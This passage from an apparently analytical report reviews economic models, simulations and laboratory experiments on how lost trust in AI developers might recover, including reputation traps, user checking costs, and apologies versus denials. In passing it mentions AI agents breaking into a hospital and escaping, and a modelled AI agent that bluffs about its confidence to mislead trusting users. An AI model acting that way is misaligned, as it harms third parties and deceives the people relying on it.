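Phelan's idea can be combined with the incident rates used earlier, 5 per cent a year for careful developers and 20 per cent for opportunistic ones. Suppose that each year an opportunistic developer has a 10 per cent chance of becoming careful, and a careful one has a 5 per cent chance of becoming opportunistic. Outsiders initially put the chance that the developer is careful at zero, perhaps because documents have proved that it knowingly broke a promise. For simplicity, opportunists cut corners every year instead of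 choosing when to do so.

Each year has two steps. Outsiders first allow for a possible change of type:

belief at the start of the year = 0.95 × old belief + 0.10 × (1 − old belief)

A clean year then multiplies the odds by 1.1875, as before. In the first year, the possibility of change raises the belief from zero to 0.10, and the clean record then raises it to 0.12. The last column of the table leaves out the update for the clean record, as if outsiders had received no news about the developer.

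| Years since the loss | Belief after clean years | Belief from the passage of time alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The belief rises just above one half (0.502) after five clean years. If types never changed, it would stay at zero forever, and even a belief starting at 0.01 would need 27 clean years to reach one half.

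Most of the recovery comes from outsiders' assumption that companies change. That assumption alone would bring the belief to 0.37 after five years, and the clean record adds only 0.13. The result depends heavily on two rates of change that nobody has measured for AI developers. If both were a fifth as large, at 2 per cent and 1 per cent, the belief would pass one half after thirteen clean years instead of five.

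The same assumption also keeps the belief from rising above 0.83, however long the clean record, because a careful developer may have turned opportunistic since its last good year. If another incident happens in the third year, while trust is recovering, the belief drops to 0.09 and doesn't pass one half until the eighth year.

Forgetting could restore trust even if developers' types never changed. If outsiders remember only recent conduct, a developer can behave well until they forget its bad years. But behaving well requires sacrifices in the meantime, and *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) notes that an impatient player has no incentive to restore its reputation.

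### When low trust sustains itself

In the worked path the developer changes by chance, whereas *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) examines when a firm would choose to improve. In the model, a firm's reputation is the market's belief that its quality is currently high. At random times the firm's quality becomes obsolete, and its new quality is high only if the firm was investing at that moment. Customers see neither the quality nor the investment, so the firm's incentive to invest depends on what kind of news reaches them.

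When the only news in a market is bad, such as a breakdown that happens only to low-quality products, high quality protects a firm from a breakdown. A firm with an excellent reputation keeps investing in quality because it has a lot to lose, while a firm with a poor reputation has little to lose and stops. Customers expect it to stop, so they don't take a year without a breakdown as evidence that it has improved, which gives it even less reason to invest. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call this trap a "shirk-hole". Two firms that start with slightly different reputations can end up at opposite extremes.

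When the only news is good, the incentives reverse. A breakthrough that only a high-quality firm could achieve raises its reputation to the maximum, so firms with the poorest reputations gain the most from one. Firms therefore invest when their reputations are poor and stop when they are excellent, which makes reputations rise and fall in cycles.

Safety incidents look much more like the bad-news case. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn give exploding computer batteries and malpractice suits as examples of bad news, and successful drug trials as an example of good news. A break-in by a developer's AI agents is similar bad news, and the public hears nothing when no agents escape. They also cite a study of eBay in which sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave. That fits the trap, although the pattern might also arise because sellers who already planned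 to leave stopped trying.

The fit isn't perfect, because careful AI developers have incidents too. When signals are imperfect and investment is cheap, there is always an equilibrium in which firms with poor reputations invest and recover. But the trap can also exist unless a clean record can raise a firm's reputation even while customers believe it isn't investing. If customers learn about quality only from incidents, a clean record can do this only when the gap between the two incident rates exceeds the rate at which quality becomes obsolete. With rates of 0.20 and 0.05 a year, the gap is 0.15, so a developer's safety work would have to stay current for nearly seven years on average to rule out the trap. AI developers replace their models far more often than that, so a developer that has lost trust could well be caught in the trap.

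An independent audit that only a well-run developer could pass would give even a distrusted company a reason to invest, because passing could restore its reputation. But Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also find that more information can lead to less investment. A firm with an excellent reputation works hard partly because one breakdown would ruin that reputation permanently, and it has less to fear if an audit could later restore it. A policy that helps distrusted developers regain trust may therefore make trusted developers less careful.

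Outsiders can also prevent trust from recovering by refusing to deal with the developer, because they then see no new evidence. Wolitzky describes a model by Ely and Välimäki in which motorists fear a crooked mechanic who always replaces the engine. An honest mechanic who has replaced many engines in a row is tempted to do only a tune-up on a car that needs a new engine, to prove he isn't the crook. Motorists foresee this and stay away, so he can't show them that he is honest. Similarly, a distrusted AI developer might try to look careful by withholding a security tool that its customers need.

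### Suffering for what others did

Outsiders often know a group's record better than any one member's. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) examines what happens to newcomers in a group whose older members have behaved badly. In the model, some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists. Each period, a member meets a new partner, who can offer a valuable task that requires trust or a safer, less valuable one. The partner may have heard that the member once cheated, but doesn't know how long the member has been in the group.

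If something tempts everyone into cheating once, the opportunists who cheated have spoiled their records and, in the model, find it best to keep cheating even after conditions return to normal. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but a partner who has heard nothing bad about someone can't tell whether that person is a newcomer or an older cheat who hasn't been caught, and so distrusts both.

How long the suspicion lasts depends on how quickly the group's membership turns over. In one example, a group has 30 per cent honest members, 10 per cent cheats and 60 per cent opportunists. A tenth of the members leave each year, and partners hear about a member's past cheating 30 per cent of the time. If partners want to be 80 per cent confident before offering the valuable task, then for twelve years they will distrust members whose records look clean, even if every opportunist who joins behaves honestly.

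An opportunist who expects twelve years of suspicion may decide that honesty isn't worth it. If every new opportunist reasons this way, the group never regains trust, even after everyone from the original episode has left. Tirole found that a short campaign against cheating can fail for the same reason. Cheating stops during the campaign, but partners remain suspicious afterwards, so opportunists have reason to cheat again.

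The AI industry fits this description only partly, because it has a handful of prominent developers and outsiders can usually tell which one had an incident. The effect should be stronger among small or new developers, whose individual records few people know. Tirole also applied the idea inside a single firm, where customers know the brand but not the employees who made the product. A period of lax management can leave behind staff who go on cutting corners. If the firm then replaces only those who leave or get caught, it may never rebuild its reputation. Tirole thought its only chance might be to dismiss the whole workforce, including honest employees, if it could afford to.

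### What new leaders would have to show

A change of leadership is the most visible way for a developer to claim that its type has changed. In Phelan's model, the loss of trust lasts when changes of type are very rare, and trust recovers slowly partly because nobody can see them. A new chief executive makes a possible change visible. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, assume that a new officeholder starts with the average reputation of the candidate pool, whatever the predecessor did. If outsiders think that 30 per cent of the people who might run an AI developer are careful, their belief that the developer is careful starts at 0.30 instead of 0.10 and passes 0.50 after three clean years instead of five.

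That head start depends on the new leader being independent of the old one. If the same board chooses a close colleague of the old chief executive, outsiders have reason to start with less trust. Dismissing the old leader is only weak evidence of change, since an opportunistic board would also remove a leader who had become a liability. More convincing evidence would be an act of restraint that sacrifices the company's own interests and that the old leadership had refused.

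In the model of Cripps and colleagues, lost trust does not return if a company's type is fixed and it still gains from cutting corners. New leaders could remove the second condition by changing the company's incentives, without persuading anyone of their good character. They might tie executives' bonuses to the findings of outside inspectors, or sign contracts under which the company owes customers large sums if it skips a promised test. Outsiders would have to be able to verify that the penalties were real and that the company couldn't quietly cancel them.

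The trap that Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn describe lasts as long as outsiders learn mainly from accidents and expect no investment in safety. A new leader who invests heavily in safety but shows outsiders no evidence of it could stay in the trap. Escaping would require a regular source of good news, such as audits by people the company can't dismiss, with a commitment to publish failures as well as passes.

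In Tirole's account, the loss of trust persists because outsiders can't tell careful members from those who took part in the earlier misconduct, so replacing one leader may achieve little. New leaders would have to show that the people who approve tests and releases have been replaced or now act differently. An AI developer could do this crudely through mass dismissal, but it would lose the engineers who understand its safeguards. It could instead record who approved each risky decision and open those records to an inspector, so that careful employees no longer share the reputation of the others.

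## Simulations: users who pay to check a developer

Customers in the reputation models receive evidence without effort and interpret it correctly, but real customers have to spend time or money to find out whether a developer kept its word, and many copy other people instead of working out the odds. Bashir and colleagues built a model that includes both the effort of checking and the copying, and looked for the conditions under which safe conduct persists.

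### The game

A user and a developer meet for ten rounds. The developer chooses safe or unsafe AI at the start and cannot switch. Safe AI costs the developer *c* = 0.5 a round. The developer earns 4 in every round in which the user adopts its product. If the product is unsafe, the developer also pays a penalty *v*, representing fines and liability, in each of those rounds. The user gains 4 from a round of safe use. A round of unsafe use is worth μ times as much, and since μ is −0.2 in the baseline, the user loses 0.8. Each check on the developer costs the user ε.

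Users follow one of five strategies:

- An *always-user* adopts the product in every round and never checks.
- A *never-user* stays away.
- A *constant checker* adopts the product in the first round, checks every round, and carries on only if the last round was safe.
- A *trusting checker* starts the same way, but after three safe rounds in a row adopts the product every time and checks only a quarter of the time. If a check then finds unsafe AI, this user goes back to constant checking.
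- A *withdrawing checker* also starts the same way, but after three unsafe rounds in a row stays away and looks again only a quarter of the time. If a check then finds safe AI, this user goes back to constant checking.

The trusting checker makes an average of 4.75 checks in ten rounds, while a constant checker makes ten. Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment with an investment game in which people checked their partner's record less when checking cost money, and less often in later rounds.

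With the baseline numbers, the average payoffs per round are:

| User | User's payoff if AI is safe | User's payoff if AI is unsafe | Developer's payoff if safe | Developer's payoff if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-user | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 4 − *v* |
| Never-user | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Constant checker | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | (4 − *v*) ÷ 10 |
| Trusting checker | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | (4 − *v*) ÷ 10 |
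| Withdrawing checker | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε | 3.5 | (4 − *v*) ÷ 10 |

All three kinds of checker abandon an unsafe developer after one round, so over ten rounds they lose 0.8 once and the developer makes only one sale.

Few checkers are needed to keep developers safe. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and there are no never-users. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 from an always-user but only 0.39 from a checker, while a safe developer earns 3.5 from either. If *x* is the share of always-users, a developer earns more by being safe as long as 3.5 is greater than 3.9*x* + 0.39(1 − *x*), which holds when *x* is below 0.886. So if a little over 11 per cent of users check, they also protect the users who don't.

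### Three places where the market can settle

Users and developers in the model copy whoever is earning more. Bashir and colleagues solved the equations for very large populations and found three stable outcomes:

1. Everyone uses safe AI without checking it. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety (*v* > *c*).
2. Everyone uses unsafe AI. This is stable if the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety and users still gain something from the unsafe product (μ > 0).
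3. Developers make unsafe AI and nobody uses it. This is stable if unsafe AI harms its users (μ < 0), whatever the penalty.

The abandoned market is the bleakest result for a developer, or an industry, that has lost trust. A developer with no users pays no penalties and saves 0.5 a round by dropping its safety work, so any user who comes back alone will probably get hurt. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn describe a trap much like this one. A bigger fine doesn't end it. Legal penalties would have to take effect before users leave, or something else would have to bring them back.

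The baseline assumes that unsafe AI hurts its users, which fits the July attack poorly because OpenAI said its own products were unaffected. For incidents of that kind, μ is probably positive, and the worrying outcome is that everyone keeps using unsafe AI. Bashir and colleagues also ran simulations with μ at +0.2. Most users adopted the product even without the trusting and withdrawing strategies, and only strong penalties made developers safe.

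### How full trust undermines itself

In the most interesting runs, the penalty is 0.1, well below the cost of safety, so only users' vigilance can keep developers safe. All strategies start equally common. When checking costs little, developers soon become safe and withdrawing checkers become the most common users. When a check costs 0.5, safety and vigilance rise and fall in cycles. When it costs 1, always-users take over at first, developers turn unsafe, and users eventually abandon the market.

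The payoffs in the table explain the cycles. Take a checking cost of 0.5:

1. While developers are safe, an always-user earns 4, a trusting checker 3.76 and a constant checker 3.5. Users copy those who don't check.
2. Once checkers fall below about 11 per cent of users, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one, and developers begin to copy it.
3. Users are slow to respond, because at this price always-users still do better than any checker until about half of developers are unsafe.
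4. After that, withdrawing checkers do better and spread. Unsafe developers lose their customers, safe ones earn more, and users can again save money by not checking.

Each user can reasonably stop checking, because they save a little and lose nothing straight away while the remaining checkers still restrain the developer. But as more users stop, eventually too few are left to restrain it.

The cost of a check determines how soon users react. At a cost of 0.1, trusting checkers overtake always-users when only 7 per cent of developers are unsafe, so users resume checking early. At a cost of 1, a check costs more than the 0.8 that a user loses in a bad round, and trusting checkers never overtake always-users. Withdrawing checkers overtake them only when about 80 per cent of developers are unsafe, and beyond 84 per cent the best strategy is to stay away altogether. This is an argument for lowering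 the cost of checking, for example by having outside evaluators publish their findings.

Cheap checking may only postpone the trouble, though. According to the stability analysis, when the penalty is below the cost of safety, the market can't settle with every developer safe unless checking is free. If checking costs anything, always-users have a small advantage in a safe market and should slowly spread. A simulation run that looks settled could be changing too slowly to notice.

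### Users who learn from experience

Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learn through Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, instead of copying one another. Each keeps a running estimate of what every strategy earns, usually picks the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. The penalty was again 0.1.

Safe conduct survived higher checking costs in this model. At a cost of 1, which had emptied the market in the copying model, enough trusting checkers remained to restrain developers. At 1.5, more developers became unsafe. At 2, the constant and trusting checkers died out, developers became unsafe and users stayed away.

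These thresholds depended heavily on how the users and developers learned. In the main runs, they experimented 1 per cent of the time. When they experimented 10 per cent of the time, 56 per cent of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2. When they instead learned four times as fast, every developer was unsafe at a cost of 1.5, and when they also hardly experimented, this happened at a cost of 1.

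This happens because quick learners soon find that checking brings them no net benefit and stop, while random experiments keep some users checking anyway. When the rate of random experiments is 10 per cent, about 6 per cent of users are checking by chance at any moment, more than half of the 11 per cent needed. In real markets, these users might be journalists, researchers and unusually cautious buyers, who check whether or not it benefits them, and a market could depend heavily on them without anyone noticing.

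### Developers that change course

A developer in *Trust or Check?* makes one choice for all ten rounds, so it can't behave well at first and then cut corners once users relax, which is the behaviour that worried Kreps and Wilson. The earlier model by Perret and colleagues, in which two equal players deal with each other repeatedly, does include such a strategy. It cooperates until the partner starts to trust and then defects for good.

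How much a cheat gains from a trusting partner depends on how often that partner still checks. In a game of about fifty rounds, a partner who checks a quarter of the time catches the cheat after about four rounds of exploitation, while one who checks 4 per cent of the time is exploited for about 21. Even so, Perret and colleagues found that trust with occasional checks remained a common strategy when such cheats were present.

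Occasional checking also has an advantage when players make honest mistakes. A constant checker sees every mistake and retaliates, which can set off a long run of retaliation on both sides. A trusting player misses some of the mistakes, and the relationship survives. In the game with the strongest temptation to cheat, trust helped cooperation most when players made mistakes 2 to 3 per cent of the time. But Perret and colleagues assumed that a player who catches a defection never trusts that partner again. They suggest that allowing trust to return might increase cooperation, or might help cheats who are patient enough to earn it a second time.

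Bashir and colleagues let users regain trust after three safe rounds, but the rule never comes into play because no developer reforms during a match. Users who have withdrawn can still check the developer without adopting its product. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) removes that option. It models an AI agent that earns a fee for each task and tells the user how confident it is, so the model applies to a company only by analogy. The user can learn how well the agent does a task only by handing the task over, so a user who stops doing so is in the same position as the motorists who avoid the mechanic. A dishonest agent can also bluff more when it is trusted, because a user who thinks it is honest attributes its failures to bad luck.

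### Controversies that feed on themselves

None of these models includes public uproar, in which one scandal leads to the next. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model it directly, for AI systems that make public decisions. They follow each person's trust *T* and perceived level of controversy *S* from one period to the next:

*T*(next) = *aWT*(now) + (1 − *a*)*T*(start) + *bS*(now)

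*S*(next) = base rate + the sum over all periods so far of γ^(age) × (α*T* + β*S*)

In the first equation, *W* averages the trust of the people someone listens to, and *a* is how much that average influences them. The rest of their trust depends on its starting level. Controversy lowers trust, so *b* is negative. In the second equation, "age" is the number of periods since each past level of trust and controversy. People remember a fraction γ of the past from one period to the next, and β measures how strongly existing controversy creates more.

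The model's α is zero or positive, so higher trust can make controversies more frequent but never less. The idea is that people give more attention to a system they trust and react strongly when it disappoints them. Lai and colleagues call this a modelling choice, not an empirical claim.

Trust recovers if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that carries a disturbance from one period to the next is below 1 in size, and doesn't recover otherwise. This eigenvalue is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each period. In the simulations, the tipping condition is roughly whether γ + β is below 1. A burst of controversy halves in between six and seven periods if the sum is 0.9, and in about 69 periods if it is 0.99. If the sum is above 1, the controversy grows by itself.

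This condition doesn't depend on the starting level of trust, so a highly trusted system can be close to collapse and a distrusted one can be quite stable. A single scandal, however large, can't make a stable system unstable, because it changes neither γ nor β. That would take a lasting change in how people remember and spread controversy.

The more familiar vicious circle, in which distrust causes controversies, requires a negative α. If everyone is identical, the system then tips when (1 − *a*)(1 − γ − β) falls to α*b*. With *a* at 0.65, α at −0.05 and *b* at −0.03, similar in size to the values in the simulations, the limit on γ + β falls only from 1 to 0.996. If α and *b* were both ten times as strong, it would fall to 0.57. Lai and colleagues did not fit the model to data, so nobody knows which case is more realistic.

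Its account of recovery also depends heavily on the anchor. A scandal upsets people in the model but teaches them nothing about who was at fault, so a stable system always returns to its old level of trust after a single shock.

### Chosen numbers and random copying

The researchers also chose the numbers in *Trust or Check?*. A checking cost of 0.5 is an eighth of what a user gains from a round of safe use, and no measurement shows whether that is high or low for an AI product. The real cost surely depends on what the user wants to know. Verifying a chatbot's answer may take a few minutes, but an ordinary customer has no way to find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised. In the model, checks always reveal the truth, and nobody learns about an unsafe developer from the news.

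The copying rule is harder to defend for developers than for users. In the simulations with 100 developers, a developer copies another, chosen at random, with a probability that depends on the difference in their payoffs. At the setting used, it copies a rival that earns 0.4 more with probability 0.51, and one that earns 0.4 less with probability 0.49. Many such small choices add up to a trend in a large population, but the AI industry has only a handful of leading companies, whose managers plan ahead and know a good deal about each other. A manager who understood the cycle might keep up safety work to avoid the crash, or might wait for users to relax and then cut corners. The simulations don't show which would happen. They also don't show how long a cycle of trust would last, since their periods don't correspond to months or years.

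## Experiments: how people react to failures, apologies and broken promises

Laboratory experiments use real people, who often play for money, instead of the simulations' copying rules. Early experiments tested Kreps and Wilson's model directly, and later ones studied lies, apologies and mistakes by AI systems.

### Lending to a stranger

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play a lending game with eight periods. In each period a new lender decides whether to lend to the same borrower, who then repays or defaults. Lenders can see everything the borrower did before. Most borrowers earn more by defaulting, but the experimenters gave some of them payoffs that made repaying the better choice, and told everyone how common these honest borrowers were. Camerer, Ho and Chong list the payoffs, in an experimental currency:

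| | Lender | Ordinary borrower | Honest borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, then repayment | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan, then default | −100 | 150 | 0 |
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Compared with not lending, a lender gains 30 if the borrower repays and loses 110 if the borrower defaults, so lending makes sense only if the chance of repayment is at least 79 per cent. In some of the experiments, a third of borrowers were honest, so a lender who expected all the others to default would never lend. Early loans make sense only if the lender expects the others to imitate honest borrowers for a while.

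With these payoffs and 33 per cent honest borrowers, the theory predicts that an ordinary borrower will imitate an honest one by always repaying in the first three periods. If they still receive loans after that, they should default with a probability of 20 per cent in the fourth period, 35, 42 and 56 per cent in the next three, and for certain in the eighth.

After many repetitions of the game, people played roughly as the theory predicts. Ordinary borrowers imitated honest ones and defaulted more as the end approached, but they repaid for longer and more often than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt suggest that lenders brought to the game a "homemade" probability of 17 per cent that a borrower with a reason to default would prefer to repay anyway. This raises a lender's starting belief that a borrower prefers to repay from 0.33 to 0.44, and the first defaults should then come in the fifth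 period instead of the fourth.

Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, reanalysed the data. He notes that the estimate was close to 17 per cent in three sets of experiments, including one with no honest borrowers, but that each estimate used only one period's data. His own method used every move and allowed some to be random. In the experiments without honest borrowers, the standard theory explained the moves so poorly that the best fit treated every move as a coin toss. Once he allowed for homemade beliefs, the share of random moves fell to 48 per cent in the first third of the sessions and 19 per cent in the last third.

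Camerer, Ho and Chong describe how lenders learned, over many sequences, to lend always in the early periods and rarely in the late ones. They add that people can arrive at such behaviour without calculating probabilities, if experienced players make short-term sacrifices to teach the others what to expect. The public probably resembles the lenders in the early sequences, whose behaviour the theory describes least accurately, because nobody watches dozens of AI developers from start to finish.

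In theory, no one should lend to a borrower who has defaulted once, since only ordinary borrowers ever default. Camerer and colleagues report that lenders behaved roughly this way, but according to Schmidt, lenders occasionally lent to someone who had defaulted. He compares them to a creditor whose payment hasn't arrived, either because the debtor is refusing to pay or because the cheque was lost in the post. The creditor is more likely to assume the cheque was lost if the debtor has always paid before. Schmidt built a model in which a strong reputation survives one default for this reason, but when he fitted it and several variants to the data, the amount of error or homemade belief needed to fit the data differed between experimental designs. The experiments therefore show that some people forgive a default, but they don't provide a standard rate of forgiveness that could be applied to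 AI developers.

The theory did worse when researchers changed the payoffs. Schmidt describes an experiment by Neral and Ochs that reduced what an ordinary borrower gained by defaulting. The theory predicts that borrowers will then behave as before and lenders will lend less, although one might expect more repayment and more lending. In the theory, each side randomises in the later periods just enough to keep the other indifferent, so if default becomes less attractive, lenders have to make repayment less rewarding too, by lending less often after it. Neral and Ochs found that both predictions were wrong. Their version had six periods and kept the same lender throughout, which may have affected the result. Even so, the finding is a reason not to use the model to predict how a new fine on AI developers would change their customers' trust, though the model gets the general pattern of early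 good conduct and late defection roughly right.

### Repair after a lie

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) added messages, which borrowers in the lending game could not send, to test whether lying makes lost trust harder to repair. In each round, a participant received 6 dollars and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If the participant passed it, the money tripled to 18 dollars and the partner decided how much to send back.

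The partner worked for the researchers and followed a script, sending back nothing in the first two rounds and 9 dollars in every later round. A participant who expected either 9 dollars or nothing would need to be at least two-thirds sure of getting the 9 dollars for passing to pay off on average.

Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a message in which the partner said they would return a substantial amount. The partner then behaved equally selfishly towards everyone, but had lied only to those who received the message. Before the third round, some participants received a promise to cooperate, some an apology, some both and some neither. The apology admitted fault and expressed regret, but offered no compensation or explanation. These messages cost the partner nothing and were not binding, so a strictly calculating participant might have ignored them.

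Participants who had been treated selfishly but not lied to recovered their trust after seeing consistent good behaviour. Those who had been lied to never fully recovered it, even after the same good behaviour, a promise and an apology. A promise significantly sped up recovery, but it worked less well after a lie.

One reason, which Schweitzer and colleagues proposed before running the experiment, is that a lie shows intent. A partner who silently keeps 18 dollars might be playing the game as they understand it, but one who first announces a generous return has set out to mislead. A lie also makes the liar's next promise less believable. However, the false messages probably also raised the expectations of participants who received them, so the same result may have disappointed them more. The design can't fully separate that disappointment from the effect of dishonesty.

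Applied to AI, the result suggests that a developer that promised safeguards and then left them out would have more trouble regaining trust than one that had the same accident but had made no promise. If so, developers have a reason not to make promises they doubt they can keep, even where a published promise would help outsiders hold them accountable. The effect on a developer that meant to keep its promise but failed is less clear. Schweitzer and colleagues define deception as intentional, but customers usually see only a statement and then conduct that contradicts it.

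The experiment also made trust easier to recover than it would be in a market. Participants learned in each round what their partner would have sent back, even when they kept their money. A customer who leaves an AI developer does not automatically get such evidence of whether it has improved.

Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, used a similar game to separate apologies from promises and found a significant interaction between them: the effect of an apology depended on whether a promise came with it. Schweitzer and colleagues had expected something similar because they saw apologies and promises as partial substitutes. Each is evidence that the person who broke trust is better than their conduct suggested, so someone who has received one learns less from the other. On that view, a developer that has already promised credible changes would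 gain less from also apologising.

### Apology or denial

In both these games, nobody could dispute what the partner had done. After an incident at a company, the facts are often in doubt for weeks, and the company has to choose whether to admit fault. Kim and colleagues studied this choice in a 2004 experiment, which Schweitzer and colleagues summarise. Participants played a manager hiring staff and watched a videotaped interview with a job candidate. The candidate was accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job, and either apologised or denied it. Participants trusted her more after an apology if the accusation was of incompetence, but more after a denial if it was of a breach of integrity.

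Observers learn from an apology that the person did it and regrets it. Whether the regret makes up for the admission can depend on the accusation, as an invented example shows. Suppose observers would rate a candidate's trustworthiness at 0.8 if she were innocent, 0.6 if she had been incompetent and 0.1 if she had cheated, and they think there is a 50 per cent chance that the accusation is true. An apology confirms her guilt but adds 0.15 for remorse, while a denial leaves the 50 per cent chance unchanged.

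| Accusation | Rating after apology | Rating after denial |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Cheating | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Showing remorse more than makes up for the small loss of trust from admitting incompetence, but falls far short of making up for the loss from admitting cheating. Denying the cheating only helps while people are unsure whether it happened. In this example, once observers are more than about 79 per cent sure that the person accused cheated, apologising works better.

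A developer accused of ignoring a known danger may therefore be tempted to deny it while the evidence is thin. Denial is riskier for a company under investigation than for a job candidate on videotape, because investigators may later obtain internal messages that prove it false. The company would then have lied as well, and in the messaging experiment participants' trust did not fully recover after lies. A developer that really did fail through incompetence seems safer admitting it. Outsiders know this too, so a quick confession of incompetence may not convince them.

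The candidate was also one person whom participants could see and hear. People may not judge a company's denial in the same way, because a company speaks through lawyers and press officers, and its staff may disagree about what happened.

### One mistake by an AI system

In the image-classifier study by Freel and colleagues, 364 participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Depending on the group, the classifier either made no error or made a severe or mild one on the first of 14 pictures, on the last or at a random point. The participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. A separate group of 117 people had rated the severity of the possible errors beforehand.

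The average trust rating was 3.03 in the severe-error groups and 3.27 in the mild-error groups. Timing mattered most in combination with severity. Trust averaged 2.72 after a severe error on the last picture and 3.35 after a mild one. Freel and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.04 for both severity and timing, where 0.01 counts as small and 0.06 as medium. However, their test statistics imply only about 0.01 for severity and nearly 0.06 for timing. When they left out the people who saw no error, severity and timing each still made a difference, but their combined effect was no longer statistically significant.

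In the military setting, a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and was not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues take this as a sign that people forgive less when the stakes are high. The evidence for that is weak, because the 16 groups had only about 23 people each. If ratings typically vary by about a point from person to person, comparisons between groups that small can reliably detect only differences of around 0.8 points or more, and correcting for many comparisons raises that threshold. The drop in the social media setting could well be real, and the larger drop in the military setting could be partly due to chance.

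The timing of the error should not matter to someone who thinks the classifier has a fixed error rate, since one mistake in 14 is the same evidence in any order. Freel and colleagues attribute the difference to recency bias, the habit of giving too much weight to the latest events, and add that a late error leaves no time for the system to regain trust. Giving recent events more weight can be sensible when the thing being judged may have changed, as with a company under new management, but a classifier is unlikely to change over a few minutes. Freel and colleagues also cite studies with different results. In one, severe robot errors did more harm at the start of an interaction, and in another, people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

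The written comments help explain the ratings. One participant wrote that the classifier had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". Many said they would use it only if a human checked its decisions. These people might remain customers without trusting the system.

The classifier's mistakes were all false alarms, where it flagged something harmless as dangerous. Freel and colleagues deliberately left out missed threats because people react differently to them. A safety incident at an AI developer is usually more like a missed threat. The participants were also judging a machine rather than its maker.

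### Whether distrust spreads

An incident at one developer might lower trust in its rivals, or in AI generally, if people think of AI as one thing. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from a survey experiment with 1,491 American adults in March and April 2024. Participants came from a panel built to represent the adult population, and about 70 per cent of those invited completed the survey. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read three short news extracts about either AI or other scientific advances, with one extract each on language, medicine and dating. The AI extracts covered the GPT models behind ChatGPT, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer and chatbots that act as romantic partners.

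People trusted the AI advances less than the others. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. In language, it seemed to come mostly from fear; in medicine, from differences in excitement; and in dating, from doubts about the benefit to society.

The size of the gap varied, which suggests that people's attitude to AI depends partly on what it is for. If so, news of a dangerous failure in hacking tests might have little effect on their trust in software that reads medical scans. However, the extracts differed in more than whether they involved AI. A romantic chatbot is very different from a non-AI discovery about dating, and people might dislike the chatbot for reasons unrelated to its use of AI.

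Nikolova and Angrisani compared two groups that had both read good news, one about AI and the other about other science. They found that AI developers start with less trust than other innovators, and that the gap is bigger among women and older people. Those groups might also react more strongly to an incident, or they might have less trust left to lose. The experiment didn't measure a change in anyone's trust, and the extracts didn't describe an incident, so the result doesn't show whether bad news about one developer affects trust in another.

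### From the laboratory to a company with a public record

Participants in the laboratory knew nothing about the past of the partner who kept the money, so the two bad rounds were their only evidence. People who have seen a developer behave acceptably for years start with more trust, and the same evidence should leave them with more. The developer's critics may remember earlier broken promises and treat a new one as confirmation. Both groups could react consistently to the same event, and their trust could still end up further from the average participant's than any of the messages moved it in the laboratory.

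The rules of a game may also make people more forgiving. Keeping the 18 dollars was a permitted move, and nobody lost more than the few dollars they had passed. A hospital that an AI agent breaks into never accepted that risk and can't opt out, the way a participant can by not passing any money. Trust games describe customers reasonably well, because customers choose whether to take the risk, but they are a poor model of victims and of officials acting for others.

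The experiments' timescales are even harder to apply to real incidents. Participants in the messaging game saw several rounds of good conduct in one sitting, and the classifier study took about 14 minutes. Outside the laboratory, trust might recover more slowly, because good conduct takes months to observe, or faster, because people forget. These experiments cannot determine which effect is stronger. "Never fully recovers" means that trust had not fully recovered by the last round.

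The ranking of the results probably carries over to companies better than their size does. Selfish behaviour did more lasting harm when it came with a lie, and a promise helped more when the person making it had not lied before. Both results follow from ordinary reasoning about evidence, which people can apply to companies as well as to strangers. The reversal in whether apology or denial works better depends much more on circumstances, particularly on how much outsiders can find out.

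A more direct test would randomly assign people to read different accounts of the same break-in by a developer's AI agents. The accounts could vary in whether the company had promised the missing safeguards, whether it disclosed the break-in before the victim did, and whether it apologised, making eight versions in all. Participants would rate that company and a rival, then rate both again six months later. In the classifier study, the gap between severe and mild errors was 0.24 points. To detect a difference that size between any two accounts, the researchers would need about 270 people per account, or nearly 2,200 in total, if ratings vary by about a point from person to person. They would have to recruit more than that, since some people would not return after six months.

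The researchers would still have to decide whether to name a real company. Participants would already have opinions of OpenAI or Anthropic and might have read about the actual events, which would blur the differences between the accounts. An invented company would avoid this, but it would have no public record, and much of the experiment's purpose would be to measure how a record changes people's reactions.

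## Case record: OpenAI's incidents of 2026 and its response

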